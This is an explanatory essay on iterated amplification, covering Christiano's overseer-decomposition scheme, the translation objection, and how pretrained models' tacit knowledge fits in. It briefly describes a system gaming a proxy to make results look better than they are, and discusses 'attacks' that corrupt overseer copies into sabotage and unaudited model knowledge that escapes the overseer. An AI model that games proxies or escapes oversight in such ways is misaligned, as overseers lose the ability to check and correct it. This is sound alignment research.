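# Pretrained language models as the starting point for iterated amplification, and the tacit knowledge they bring

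## How amplification works, and how pretrained models came into it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do nor grade reliably. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with copies of the improved system. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), developed the idea, and OpenAI published the first experiments with it in October 2018.

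Amplification addresses a shortage of training signal, meaning feedback on how well a learning system has done. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains that the rules supply this signal in Go and human labels supply it in image recognition, but nobody can readily label designs for a city's transit network as good or bad, because the results take about ten years to show. In such cases, trainers use a proxy such as user satisfaction, and a system that pursues the proxy hard enough may learn to make its results look better than they are. Amplification instead builds the signal from small judgments that a person can make.

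In the earliest versions, the AI system started with no abilities, and a person supplied the competence. Practical versions start with a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned to predict large amounts of mostly human-written text before any training for a particular job. Perez's thesis on such models describes pretraining as prediction tasks on unlabelled text alone, such as guessing the next word or a missing one. For next-word prediction, training adjusts the network's weights θ (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the sum of log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the log-probability of each word x_t given the words before it. Predicting text well takes some grasp of grammar, manners and medicine, none of which appear in the formula, so the weights come to hold skills that nobody wrote down as rules.

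Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that people can use but cannot fully state, such as a translator's sense of idiom. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who popularized the term, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One objection to amplification is that splitting a task into small questions loses this kind of knowledge. Whether a pretrained model restores it, and under what conditions, depends on where the model is used in the amplification loop.

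### The loop and its limit

Write H for the human, M for the model, and Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. The notation comes from Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help with it.
2. A copy of M answers Q₁. H reads the answer, writes further subquestions, and after k of them gives an answer A to Q.
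3. A new model learns from many pairs (Q, A) to give A as soon as it sees Q.
4. The new model takes M's place, and H can now attempt harder questions.

The first two steps are amplification. Splitting questions within those steps is called decomposition, and it requires subquestions that a copy can answer without seeing the whole task. Step 3, distillation, replaces this slower, many-call process with a single call to one model. H is the overseer, a person or a model standing in for one, who splits questions, answers the smallest ones and combines the results.

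To reduce the time needed from H, Christiano and colleagues trained a further network, H′, on transcripts of H's decisions, each of the form (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A), and used H′ to generate most of the training pairs. They expected H′ to need far less data than the student because it learns only to split questions and combine answers, not to solve whole tasks.

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a summary whose opening part Christiano reviewed, explains that a round is worth running only if the system gains more ability from amplification than it loses in distillation. The loss can be severe because a tree of calls that grows exponentially with the size of the problem will not in general fit into one call, as Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller note in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2019).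 In the steps above, the student is trained to imitate Amp(M), which Hubinger calls imitative amplification, but Christiano says in his comments on the 2020 summary that he prefers training the student to maximise the overseer's approval.

With perfect imitation and endless rounds, the process would settle at a point where M and Amp(M) give the same answers. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It consists of a human who can consult copies of themselves, who can in turn consult further copies, and so on. Hubinger notes that reaching it would take infinite data, model size and training time.

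After any finite number of rounds, the starting model matters. Suppose H always consults two copies of the model, and imitation is perfect. Then M₁ imitates one human who made two calls to the initial model M₀. M₂ imitates a tree of three humans with four calls to M₀ at the bottom, and Mₙ imitates 2ⁿ − 1 humans with 2ⁿ calls at the bottom. If M₀ answers at random, H ignores its answers, and all the competence in the tree is human. If M₀ is a pretrained model, the calls return usable answers, and there is one more of them than there are humans. HCH, the limit of this process, has no bottom layer and is defined only in terms of H, so the idealisation on which the argument for the method's safety largely rests leaves out the pretrained start.

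HCH also makes the objection from tacit knowledge more precise. Hubinger writes that if trees of humans cannot reproduce intuitive flashes of insight, and the hardest thinking needs such flashes, then a system that imitates HCH will fall short of what people want from advanced AI. He adds that the relevant humans are the ones who would supply the training data, who may have been trained to break problems down. This weakens the objection somewhat, since people can get better at decomposing problems.

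### The experiments of 2018

In the first experiments, a hard-coded algorithm played the part of H. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the work, explains that using a real human would have introduced complications and that the team had put this off. The student, called X, was not a language model, though it was a Transformer, the type of network that also underlies modern language models. It had a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols and began by answering at random, and the authors describe no pretraining.

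Christiano and colleagues set it five algorithmic tasks:

| Task | Question | How the algorithm playing H splits it (simplified) | Calls to that algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does item x end up after k applications of one shuffle of 64 items? | Apply the shuffle half as many times, then do so again from the result | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition and evaluate the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
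| Wildcard search | What does a function sum to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one vertex to another in a network of 64? | Find the next vertex on the way and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains vertex x? | Find a vertex nearer to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |

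To find where item x lands after four applications of the shuffle, H asks X where it lands after two, receives y, and asks where y lands after two. Questions about two applications break down into questions about one, which a look-up always answers correctly. H never sees the whole shuffle, but X does and has to learn to answer for any number of applications up to 64 in a single call.

X performed nearly as well as an identical network that learned directly from the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm playing H, while ordinary supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples. This is good evidence that the loop can run stably without an outside measure of success. However, the paper states that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can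 decompose messy human tasks.

The network started from random weights, but the researchers' design choices gave it some help. They chose a network design suited to sets of facts, raised the size of the problems from 8 to 64 as the student improved, and picked a distribution of questions that covered the subquestions too. The network still began with no knowledge of language or the world, and no tendency to answer one way or another. X's knowledge of the answers came from the look-ups and from H's decisions.

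The experiments also don't address the dispute over tacit knowledge, because the stand-in for H was a rule that could be written out in full and so had nothing tacit to lose. Starting from random weights also didn't produce a student whose reasoning anyone could follow. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as a way to generate training data, and the finished student may solve the problem in a totally different way, using shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Distillation therefore produced opaque weights even before pretrained models were used, and pretraining adds content that was in the weights before H made any decision.

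### Where a pretrained model can enter

Christiano and colleagues expected that predicting H on realistic tasks might take "a high-quality language model". As of mid-2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no published research on amplification for natural language. They pointed out that one model could learn to answer questions, split them into subquestions and combine the subanswers, because each task turns one piece of text into another. General-purpose language models soon made much of that training unnecessary, because they can respond to a question in English with a plausible answer or list of subquestions without being trained for amplification.

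A pretrained model can supply the student's starting weights, answer subquestions in the human's place, or write the decomposition. Many designs use the model for more than one of these jobs, and each job brings in its learned knowledge in a different way.

When the student starts from pretrained weights, distillation adjusts a network that already gives answers. The amplified answers correct it on the questions they cover. On other questions, and in wording or emphasis that the training pairs don't determine, it will probably behave much as it did after pretraining. *STaR* describes a loop that uses this kind of student. A language model writes out reasoning for many questions, and the researchers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, train the model on it, and repeat. The known answers provide an outside check that amplification lacks. Han, Babuschkin and colleagues ran a related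 cycle on a pretrained model's own translations in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only*.

Recent work keeps the distillation step and changes what surrounds it. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a model that writes prompts for other models receives rounds of textual criticism during training. The corrections are gradually absorbed into its weights, so it can write the corrected prompt on the first attempt. *SAGE-32B* (2026) uses the phrase "Distillation and Amplification" more loosely, for a pipeline in which a smaller model learns from five million synthetic records of a larger model, DeepSeek, working through tasks with software tools. The teacher is another pretrained network, no human combines subanswers, and habits from the teacher's own training can pass to the student without anyone examining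 them.

A model that answers subquestions draws on the knowledge in its weights at every call, even if nobody trains a student model on the results. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), from the research organisation Ought, describes a method in which people design and refine the steps and a language model carries them out. Its opening example is the question of whether a study on drowning used a placebo. One step finds the passages about the trial's arms (the groups that received different treatments), another extracts the arms, which are a video about drowning and a video about dog bites, and the last decides which of them, if any, is the placebo. People can read every interim output, but at the last step the model still has to supply background knowledge that people rarely think to write down, namely that a video about dog bites can serve as a placebo.

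If the model also writes the decomposition, its weights determine which considerations come up at all. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes decomposition as a function G that turns a problem p₀ into a list of subproblems {p₁, …, pₙ}, and notes that G can be applied again to any subproblem that is still too hard. A reader can check each subproblem on the list, but it is much harder to notice one that G left out. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) studies a version called factored decomposition, in which a model writes the subquestions and then answers each one in a new context, without the rest of the conversation. This keeps information from the other answers out of the context, but every copy of the model still has whatever is in the shared weights.

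GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already made it practical to test how far this can go with no human in the loop. EleutherAI, a research collective, had GPT-3 both split and solve nested arithmetic functions after seeing a few worked examples. At the simplest level, it got 22.0% right with decomposition and 2.8% when it answered directly. One level deeper, the figures were 5.7% and 0.6%. On word problems with five answer options, worked solutions in the prompt brought no real gain. GPT-3 scored 22.5% at best with them and 21.8% with no examples, while guessing would give 20%. Models passed these scores long ago, but EleutherAI's explanation for the failure on word problems is still relevant. The worked solutions often left out steps, such as the relation between distance, speed and time, that the people who wrote them had presumably applied without stating. Decomposition helped when the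 steps were explicit, but otherwise the model had to have the missing knowledge already, and GPT-3 mostly could not use it.

Some descriptions of amplification also reduce or remove the human's role. Ought's *Amplification*, a chapter of a 2022 tutorial, defines it as agents making subcalls to copies of themselves, without mentioning a person. Hubinger lets M take H's place some fixed fraction of the time, or more often when M is confident, and he regards the resulting procedure as effectively the same. That is fair for a model that has learned only from H, but a pretrained model may be confident in answers that H never taught it and would not have given.

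### One question, two starts

Suppose someone has written a short note to turn down a neighbour's dinner invitation and asks whether it is kind enough to send.

When the model starts from random weights and learns by imitating a human, H, H does almost all the work in the first round. The helpers return gibberish, so H reads the note, finds it curt, and suggests adding a line that proposes another evening. After training on many such verdicts, the student M₁ can give simple ones itself. H now splits the question, asking copies of M₁ whether the note thanks the neighbour, whether the reason sounds like an excuse, and whether the last line is cold. The copies answer roughly as H would have, H weighs their answers, and M₂ learns the combined verdict.

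Much tacit knowledge survives this. H doesn't have to be able to say what makes a line cold, because M₁ learns from examples of H's verdicts rather than from a stated rule. Judgment about the note as a whole is harder to preserve. The thanks, the reason and the closing line may each pass while the full note still reads as a brush-off. H can catch that here because the note is short enough to read in full. But amplification is meant for cases like the hundred-page design document in the 2018 paper, where H looks at small parts and has to trust that the subquestions together covered everything important.

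The same question can be put to a pretrained model, following Ought's tutorial. At depth 0, in the terms of Ought's *Recursive amplification*, the model answers directly, and it may well already judge the note abrupt. At depth 1, the model first breaks the question into two to five subquestions, using a prompt like the one in Ought's *Asking subquestions*. Separate calls answer these, and a final call receives the original question and the subanswers. At depth 2, each subquestion gets subquestions of its own. In Ought's *One-step amplification*, which uses the effect of creatine on cognition as its example, the final prompt instructs the model to use the subanswers as background information "where helpful", so the model may set them aside and answer from its weights.

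This model learned what sounds cold from a vast amount of correspondence, fiction and advice, without anyone teaching it about neighbours. It may well notice the brush-off that H's three subquestions missed. It may equally apply the conventions of office email to a street where a long excuse gives more offence than a short refusal. The list of subquestions and answers could look the same in both cases. If the same model is also the student, distillation then trains it to reach the verdict without the list.

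The model contributed unaudited knowledge here, meaning knowledge that affects its answers although no person or trusted process has examined it. Some of it is the tacit skill that decomposition threatened to lose, and some may be error or prejudice. The loop has no step that distinguishes the two. Starting from a pretrained model also changes the overseer's position. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes described the aim of amplification and related methods as an overseer that has all the model's knowledge and can therefore oversee it adequately. A randomly initialized model starts well behind the overseer and gains ability only as the amplified overseer does, whereas a pretrained model may have a great deal of knowledge that H lacks before the first round of amplification.

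Decomposing a task loses tacit skill but produces steps that a person took or could check. A pretrained model may bring back the skill without those steps. It is unclear whether the knowledge in the model's weights makes up for what decomposition loses or defeats the purpose of decomposing.

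## The translation objection and the overseer who sees only small pieces

Translation is the standard example of a skill that is hard to decompose. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, raised it as an objection to amplification, and Christiano accepted the core of it. A woman who grew up with French and English has learned to translate from countless French phrases and their English meanings. She can't break this skill into smaller steps, because it is stored in the strengths of the connections between her neurons and works only on the kind of input she learned from, a whole sentence in its context. If ten copies of her each see two words, none of them can use the skill to translate the sentence.

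Christiano had already described a simpler version of this obstacle in 2016. Suppose a person's brain holds a random function f from strings of 0s and 1s to a single bit. She hears one digit per second and then gives the value of f, and asking her is the only way to find that value. If she works for N seconds at a time, an amplified system can evaluate f on strings of up to N digits. The values for strings of N + 1 digits are independent of the values for shorter strings, so more copies of her and more rounds of amplification don't help.

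Christiano thinks how much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is noise, the system loses nothing. If f holds facts about what the person values, a system without them could still avoid obviously terrible outcomes and stay under human control while it learned more. It matters most when f holds information about how to predict or act effectively, because a rival system that has f may outcompete one that doesn't. Translation is an example, since ordinary machine learning picks it up directly from pairs of sentences. But French, unlike a random function, has grammar and a dictionary, so the meaning of a long sentence depends on the meanings of shorter phrases. Dai and Christiano disagreed about how much of a translator's skill the system could rebuild from those regularities.

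### Why the overseer sees so little

The amplification loop allows H to read the whole sentence. William Saunders, who co-wrote the 2019 list of amplification projects with Evans, distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and reads as much of the input as time allows, so one who knows French can translate the sentence directly. A low-bandwidth, or limited, overseer may look only at inputs from a small, finite set. This limit covers both the original question and the answers to subquestions. Christiano preferred the limited kind for security reasons.

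He was worried about attacks, meaning any series of messages after which a copy of H stops cooperating with the person it is working for. An attack could be a threat or a clever argument for sabotage. Attacks are harder to deal with than random lapses. If one copy in a million goes wrong by chance, the others can notice and correct it, but if ten copies read the same corrupting argument, all ten may stop cooperating. Saunders adds that a corrupted copy can pass the attack on to others, and that a larger tree gives the attack more chances to get in.

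Christiano hoped to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Suppose H can split every question more complex than some level k₀ into strictly simpler questions, and the simplest attack on a single person has complexity k_A. If k_A is greater than k₀, the group can break any dangerous input into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

This needs a measure of complexity. Christiano's tentative one imagines a person who picks questions at random using a mixture of strategies. If μ(Q) is the probability that question Q comes up, its complexity is k(Q) = −log μ(Q). Half the time, the person thinks of a random question and then picks one of the N subquestions that would come up in answering it. A subquestion Q′ that could come from any of the parent questions Q₁, Q₂, … therefore satisfies

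μ(Q′) ≥ (1/2N) · Σ μ(Qᵢ).

For example, "When did this happen?" might help answer either "Did this event cause the Great Depression?" or "Did this event result from the Spanish flu?" Under the formula, a subquestion Q′ is always simpler than its parent if that parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents, where N is the number of subquestions per question. With 16 subquestions per question, the threshold is 1/32, so each subquestion must omit about five bits of information about which question it came from.

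Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one, but it does show why translation suffers. A subquestion counts as simpler here because nobody could guess the original question from it, while a translator needs to know what surrounds a phrase to translate it well. Removing that context protects the overseer but makes the translation worse. Christiano accepted this loss for the sake of security. He was not trying to get rid of tacit knowledge and did not claim that it was dangerous in itself.

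### How small the pieces are

Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and quite unsafe relying on 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could read at each end of that range:

| Kind of input | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
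| Any phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

A set of 10⁸ inputs corresponds to about 27 bits of information. Ten words fit into that only if they average less than three bits each, which means a reader could guess much of the text in advance. A translator's judgment often matters most for unusual wording, which carries more bits per word, so fewer words fit.

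The lower figure comes from a rough estimate of how many questions people could test. One person making up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Christiano guessed that testers looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. If so, a year's work by ten people would equal between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, so a small team could cover 10⁸. The same team would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover 10³⁰, even at the most favourable rate.

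Both thresholds are Christiano's intuitions about a thoughtful AI researcher briefed by colleagues on the known dangers, and he reported no search for attacks. Such a search would also show only that attacks are rare among the questions people think of. The team would probably miss an attack that came up once in ten billion random draws. The numbers are also loose, since Christiano elsewhere described an overseer who can answer the billion most common questions, ten times the number he felt safe with.

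### Replacing the overseer with a table

Saunders points out that a person who only ever sees inputs from a finite set could answer all of them in advance. A lookup table of those answers could then do the person's job. If the person sometimes gives different answers to the same question, the table could list several answers to it. So anyone who doubts that a task can be done by consulting a fixed table many times should also doubt that a limited overseer can do it.

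At 30 seconds per answer, 400 people working full time could fill in a table of 10⁸ entries in about a year. The more serious difficulty is that people would have to work out beforehand how to split hard problems into questions this small, without relying on an overseer who sees the whole problem and uses common sense. Saunders therefore thinks it is misleading to say that such a system learns to reason from humans. As he describes it, humans first work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI system learns from that reasoning.

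This led Dai to ask why anyone would need amplification if people can specify the reasoning precisely enough to write it as a program. Christiano gave two answers and thought the first mattered more. A program might be correct but exponentially slow, in which case amplification could train a fast approximation to it. And a person who answers small questions can still do much that nobody knows how to write as code. Saunders's example of the second is a question about what one word could mean in a given position. A program could answer it with a dictionary. Dai replied that dictionaries exist when Saunders argued that, in a world without them, it would be far easier to prepare a person to answer such questions than to write a dictionary.

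A lookup table can hold a good deal of tacit knowledge. An English speaker filling in the entry for "What might 'sit still' mean?" uses a feel for the language that they may not be able to explain. Saunders says something similar about a copy of H that sees only one word. The copy understands the word and can imagine sentences in which it would be ambiguous, but can't find out which of those sentences the word came from.

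An overseer who sees only small inputs can therefore still use any knowledge that a short input brings to mind, even if no one could state it, and loses only the knowledge that needs a longer input. Limiting the input also doesn't ensure that the remaining knowledge is correct. If H has learned a wrong idea of what "undisciplined" implies, the table will repeat the mistake every time. The same would be true if a pretrained model filled in the table.

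### Taking one sentence apart

Christiano thought even a simple decomposition of translation would probably work. He divided the task into finding the meaning of the source text and expressing that meaning in the target language. Copies of H would work out what a phrase means by asking whether it is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and how similar phrases are used in a database of sentences. The representation of meaning would get richer over successive rounds and come to include connotation.

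Dai asked to see this done for a sentence that he had chosen for its subtle ambiguity. Its subject is "Some of the undisciplined children in his class", and the rest is "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". That makes 20 words, twice what an overseer limited to 10⁸ inputs could read at once. Christiano's sketch starts with finding the meaning:

1. H receives a pointer to the list of words, which is a reference that H can pass on without reading what it refers to. H goes through every way of cutting the list in two. For 20 words, there are 19.
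2. For each cut, copies of H list the most plausible meanings of the left part and of the right part, and say how plausible each one is.
3. For each pair of meanings, another copy says what the two parts could mean together and how plausible the combination is.
4. H compares the results and keeps the most plausible.

One of the cuts falls between the subject and the verb. The left part is a noun phrase that refers to {y} and whose use implies {x}, where each pair of braces is a pointer to another message. The right part is a verb phrase that attributes {w} to its subject and whose use implies {z}. The copy that joins the parts can conclude that {y} has property {w} and that {x} and {z} are implied, without looking inside any of the four messages. This part of the sketch works well and shows how copies that see very little could still put together the grammar of a long sentence.

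The ambiguity is much harder for this method. The obvious reading is that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still. Christiano took the other reading to be that the undisciplined children generally tended not to be able to sit still. He wrote that the system would have to go a lot deeper to find this reading, and he wasn't sure it could do so without either searching a very large database for the idiomatic use or looking through nearby meanings that the speaker might have confused with the obvious one. He also acknowledged that there might be another grammatical reading he hadn't noticed. Fluent readers miss ambiguities too, but those who notice this one can do so without searching a database.

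Most of the translator's skill is now needed to judge how plausible each reading is. Copies of H would have to work out what follows from a reading, what else the speaker could have said to express the same thing, and how likely anyone is to want to say it. Christiano named these questions but didn't work through any of them, and he left the contents of {w}, {x}, {y} and {z} blank. His example shows how small pieces of meaning could be combined, but not how the copies would make the judgments that Dai thought they would lose.

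The full tree would also be enormous. There are about 1.8 billion ways to split 20 words in two repeatedly until only single words remain. But all of them reuse the same 210 stretches of consecutive words, so a system that stored its answers would need to interpret each stretch only once. The lists of possible meanings are harder to limit, because the system would have to investigate how plausible each meaning is.

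Christiano's confidence came mostly from practice. He had often played a game in which someone names a task that seems impossible to split and he proposes a way to split it, and he found it very hard to get stuck. He had also played three rounds of a related game in which two debaters make ever simpler claims about an image, for example that it shows a cat, that the cat has pointed ears, and that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees. At the end, the judge may look at a single pixel. Christiano thought an honest debater could win this game quite easily, and he took that as strong evidence that amplification could classify images. But three informal rounds are little evidence, and the debaters presumably knew what the picture showed before they argued about it, so they could rely on ordinary human vision to choose their claims.

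### Letting the skill go

In his main reply to Dai, Christiano proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway and accept that the translations would get worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the system might retain no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He called the person at the base of such a system an "impoverished overseer".

The argument then depends on whether impoverished overseers are still universal, meaning that enough of them working together could reason at any level of sophistication, even though they lack particular facts and skills. If they are, they can learn French from dictionaries, pairs of sentences and the advice of human translators. The system would store what it learned in a form as rich as anything an ordinary machine learning system could acquire. Christiano sees the bilingual woman's French as information that she once took in from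 the world and that a system can take in again. To refute him, someone would need to show that people who had never learned French could not find a good way to learn it, however many copies of them worked together and however much data they had.

Christiano uses "core for reasoning" to mean a small set of questions and answers that would be enough for universality. Assuming that amplification works well at all, he thought there was about a 50% chance that the core would be explicit and well understood, and an equal chance that it would be messy and learned from humans. In the second case, a successful system would rest on reasoning that nobody had fully written down.

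Learning from outside sources also brings back the security problem. Christiano acknowledged that the system would have to weigh the benefits of outside information against the risks, and he claimed only to have separated this problem from training the system. Dai argued that it is the same problem. If the system shows a human expert a large amount of text, an attack in the text could corrupt the expert, and the system would then learn from corrupted advice. If it shows the expert only small pieces, it loses the expert's tacit skill, just as it lost H's. This worry seems minor for everyday French, where the sentences are harmless and many good translations already exist.

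The problem is more serious for the skill of being helpful, which was Dai's larger concern. To carry out a request well, an assistant has to work out what the person meant, notice ambiguous wording, and balance the request against what the person cares about. Dai expected that people do much of this, like translation, with knowledge they can't inspect. A limited overseer would then take requests too literally without realising it. Christiano answered that such an overseer could make mistakes and still be trying to help, and he hoped its understanding of users would improve as amplification went on. This answer separates good intentions from ability, but it doesn't explain how the overseer would regain the ability.

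### Whether the detour is harder than the skill

Dai argued that even if impoverished overseers are universal, they may take too long to be useful. In Christiano's decomposition, the system has to become good at linguistics before it can translate. When Dai wrote this in 2018, machine learning could produce a translator from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew it could not produce a system that used linguistic theory to work out how to translate. A developer who trained a translator directly would therefore have a working one sooner. Language models have since learned both to translate and to discuss grammar, so linguistics is now a weaker example.

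Christiano agreed that all of amplification requires subtasks that are not much harder to learn than the task itself. The size of the tree matters less, because the student model from the previous round stands in for most of it. But the student has to be able to learn every kind of subtask in the tree. If it can't learn one, the branches that depend on that subtask can't be completed.

Dai's second example, which does not depend on the state of language technology, is predicting some property of a molecule. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics might simulate the molecule through a vast number of tiny steps, but that would probably be much harder for a model to learn than the property itself. An overseer who doesn't know quantum mechanics would first have to discover it. Christiano replied that the system needn't do either and should instead find whatever pattern lets a directly trained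 model make the prediction. Sometimes this would be a rule that works although nobody can see any structure in it, and it would then need a separate argument that it is safe to use.

Dai asked why, in that case, the overseer shouldn't simply train ordinary models on the data and consult them. Christiano agreed that this could happen, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. He added that the amplified overseer would probably still need to reproduce or verify most of the reasoning implicit in such a model. In translation, a network trained on pairs of sentences could restore the lost skill, but the limited overseer would then have to check how the network works. This would be as hard as before, because it again requires judging whole sentences.

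### Tracing a mistake through the tree

Dai also doubted that an amplified translator could learn from its mistakes. Suppose the target language can't preserve the ambiguity in the sentence about the children, so the system has to choose a reading, and a customer reports that it chose the wrong one. One large subtree estimated how plausible the first reading was, another did the same for the second, and the mistake could be anywhere in either. In a neural network, backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. In amplification, H doesn't change, and nobody has an equally simple way to find the step that went wrong. A programmer fixing ordinary translation software would check whether the intermediate results sounded right, but a limited overseer doesn't see enough of the text to do that.

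Saunders suggested a procedure closer to backpropagation. It starts from the final answer, where the correct result is known, works out how each subanswer would have to change to produce that result, and then repeats this further down the tree. The system would keep its background knowledge as readable sentences that the procedure could edit. In his example, a system breaks a vase because its notes contain nothing about vases, adds a note that vases are breakable, and handles the next one more carefully.

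This might work for missing facts. One pass takes about as much work as running the tree the first time, though the procedure may need many passes. Mistakes that every copy of H shares are harder to fix. Dai's example is implicature, the linguists' term for what a speaker suggests without saying it. If H has never come across the concept, no copy will propose it as the missing piece, and running the tree again with different random choices won't help. Saunders agreed that randomness would not fix this kind of error, but thought that feedback on the final answer might.

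Christiano expected to add each failure to a store of experience rather than repair trees in this way. He would rely on the system to consider those failures in later decisions, and he aimed for fewer errors than a directly trained system would make. Dai pointed out that a system able to recover a missing linguistic concept from its failures could presumably do scientific research in general. No particular task could then count as evidence against amplification, because its defenders could always answer that the system would invent whatever it needed.

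Christiano replied that research wasn't necessary, because the directly trained system learns from experience in some way that doesn't involve doing science, and amplification should learn the same way. When Dai asked how amplification would find that mechanism, Christiano said that some trial and error was unavoidable and called for care, because searching for whatever works brings back the ordinary safety problems of machine learning. Pretraining is a very large search of this kind.

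## The case that pretraining supplies what decomposition loses

Dai's translation example assumes that the skill sits in one translator's brain and that she may see only a few words at a time. A pretrained language model, by contrast, has learned from many translators and bilingual writers who had the whole text in front of them, and developers can copy its weights and run the model as often as they like. They can call it at every step of a decomposition, including the last, where it reads the full sentence together with the subanswers. The system then uses the skill without anyone having to put it into words.

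The largest gap in Christiano's attempt to decompose the sentence about the undisciplined children was judging how plausible each reading is, and pretraining would fill it. Pretraining gives a model practice at very similar judgments, because a model that predicts the next word also assigns a probability to any sentence in any context. The system also avoids the detour through linguistics that worried Dai.

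Pretraining still cannot supply some hidden knowledge. If people had written down the value of Christiano's random function f for a million strings, a network could memorise those values but could not use them to predict f for any other string. Copying works for skills with regularities that a network can learn from examples. These include French and presumably most of what Dai had in mind, since people learn those skills from examples too. The system also needs at least one call in which the model reads the whole input, which gives up some of the protection that Christiano wanted from a limited overseer.

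### Learning a judgment that its holder can't explain

It may seem odd that a model could learn something from people who can't put it into words. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives a simple mathematical model of how this happens. An object, such as a text or an image, is a list of p attributes q₁, …, q_p, each equal to 1 or −1. Its quality is the weighted sum

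a = q₁w₁ + q₂w₂ + … + q_pw_p.

People use tacit weights when they judge an object, but report a different, explicit set when asked how they judged it. A computer is given only the objects and the verdicts. After enough varied examples, only the tacit weights fit this data, so the computer learns those rather than the ones people report.

Suppose someone judges a note declining a neighbour's invitation only by whether it thanks the neighbour, gives a long excuse, and proposes another evening. Her tacit weights are 2, −1 and 3, but she believes that excuses help, so her explicit weights are 2, 1 and 3. If she follows her explicit weights, she includes all three and writes a note she would score at 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. Leaving out the excuse reverses the sign of its weight, so that note would score 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. She would recognise the better note if she saw it, but her rule would never lead her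 to write it. A computer that has learned her tacit weights from her verdicts can find it by trying all eight combinations.

Cunningham describes four other ways for an imitator to do better than the people it imitates. It can average out their random errors, answer each question the way specialists do, combine facts that no single person has, or start from better assumptions about which patterns to expect. The second and third matter here because HCH consists of copies of one human. In Cunningham's example, one person has learned the weight w₂ and another has learned w₃. A computer that learns from both can answer a question that depends on both weights, but a tree of copies of either person would first have to find the missing weight elsewhere.

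Imitation can fall short in the same model. If people record only some of what they have observed, the computer will generally do worse than they do on the rest, which is a reason to test hands-on skills that people practise more than they write about. If people write at length about things they don't understand, the computer learns a mixture of good and bad weights. Cunningham also assumes, for simplicity, that people's tacit knowledge is perfect. His model therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates.

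Cunningham found the evidence unclear when he wrote. Many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth, so they can't show that a model is better than the people who labelled them. His most relevant example is a model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. This could happen if rating summaries draws on tacit knowledge that writing them does not, but Cunningham cautions that the human writers may not have been trying to do the same thing as the model.

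Even if the weights hold a skill, an ordinary question may not bring it out. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. The model would answer a question about where Venus will be on 16 June as an astronomer would, but if given the opening words of an observation report for that date, it might complete them according to the pattern. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to use or report what it has already learned, as opposed to teaching it something new.

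### A teacher without the skill

In amplification, the overseer would have to do the eliciting, and the overseer may lack the skill in question. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a teacher can bring out an ability that it doesn't have. The OpenAI team first released this work in 2023, and used a small model as the teacher:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers, meaning that they trained it further for one particular task.
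2. The small model labelled new examples and made many mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score).

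A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would recover 0% of the gap. On 22 standard language tasks, students from the GPT-4 family recovered more than 20% even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered over half. The team then added a training term that reinforced the student's confident answers when they conflicted with the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

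Results were worse for predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like Dai's example of being helpful. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on weak labels would not be enough on its own to align superhuman models.

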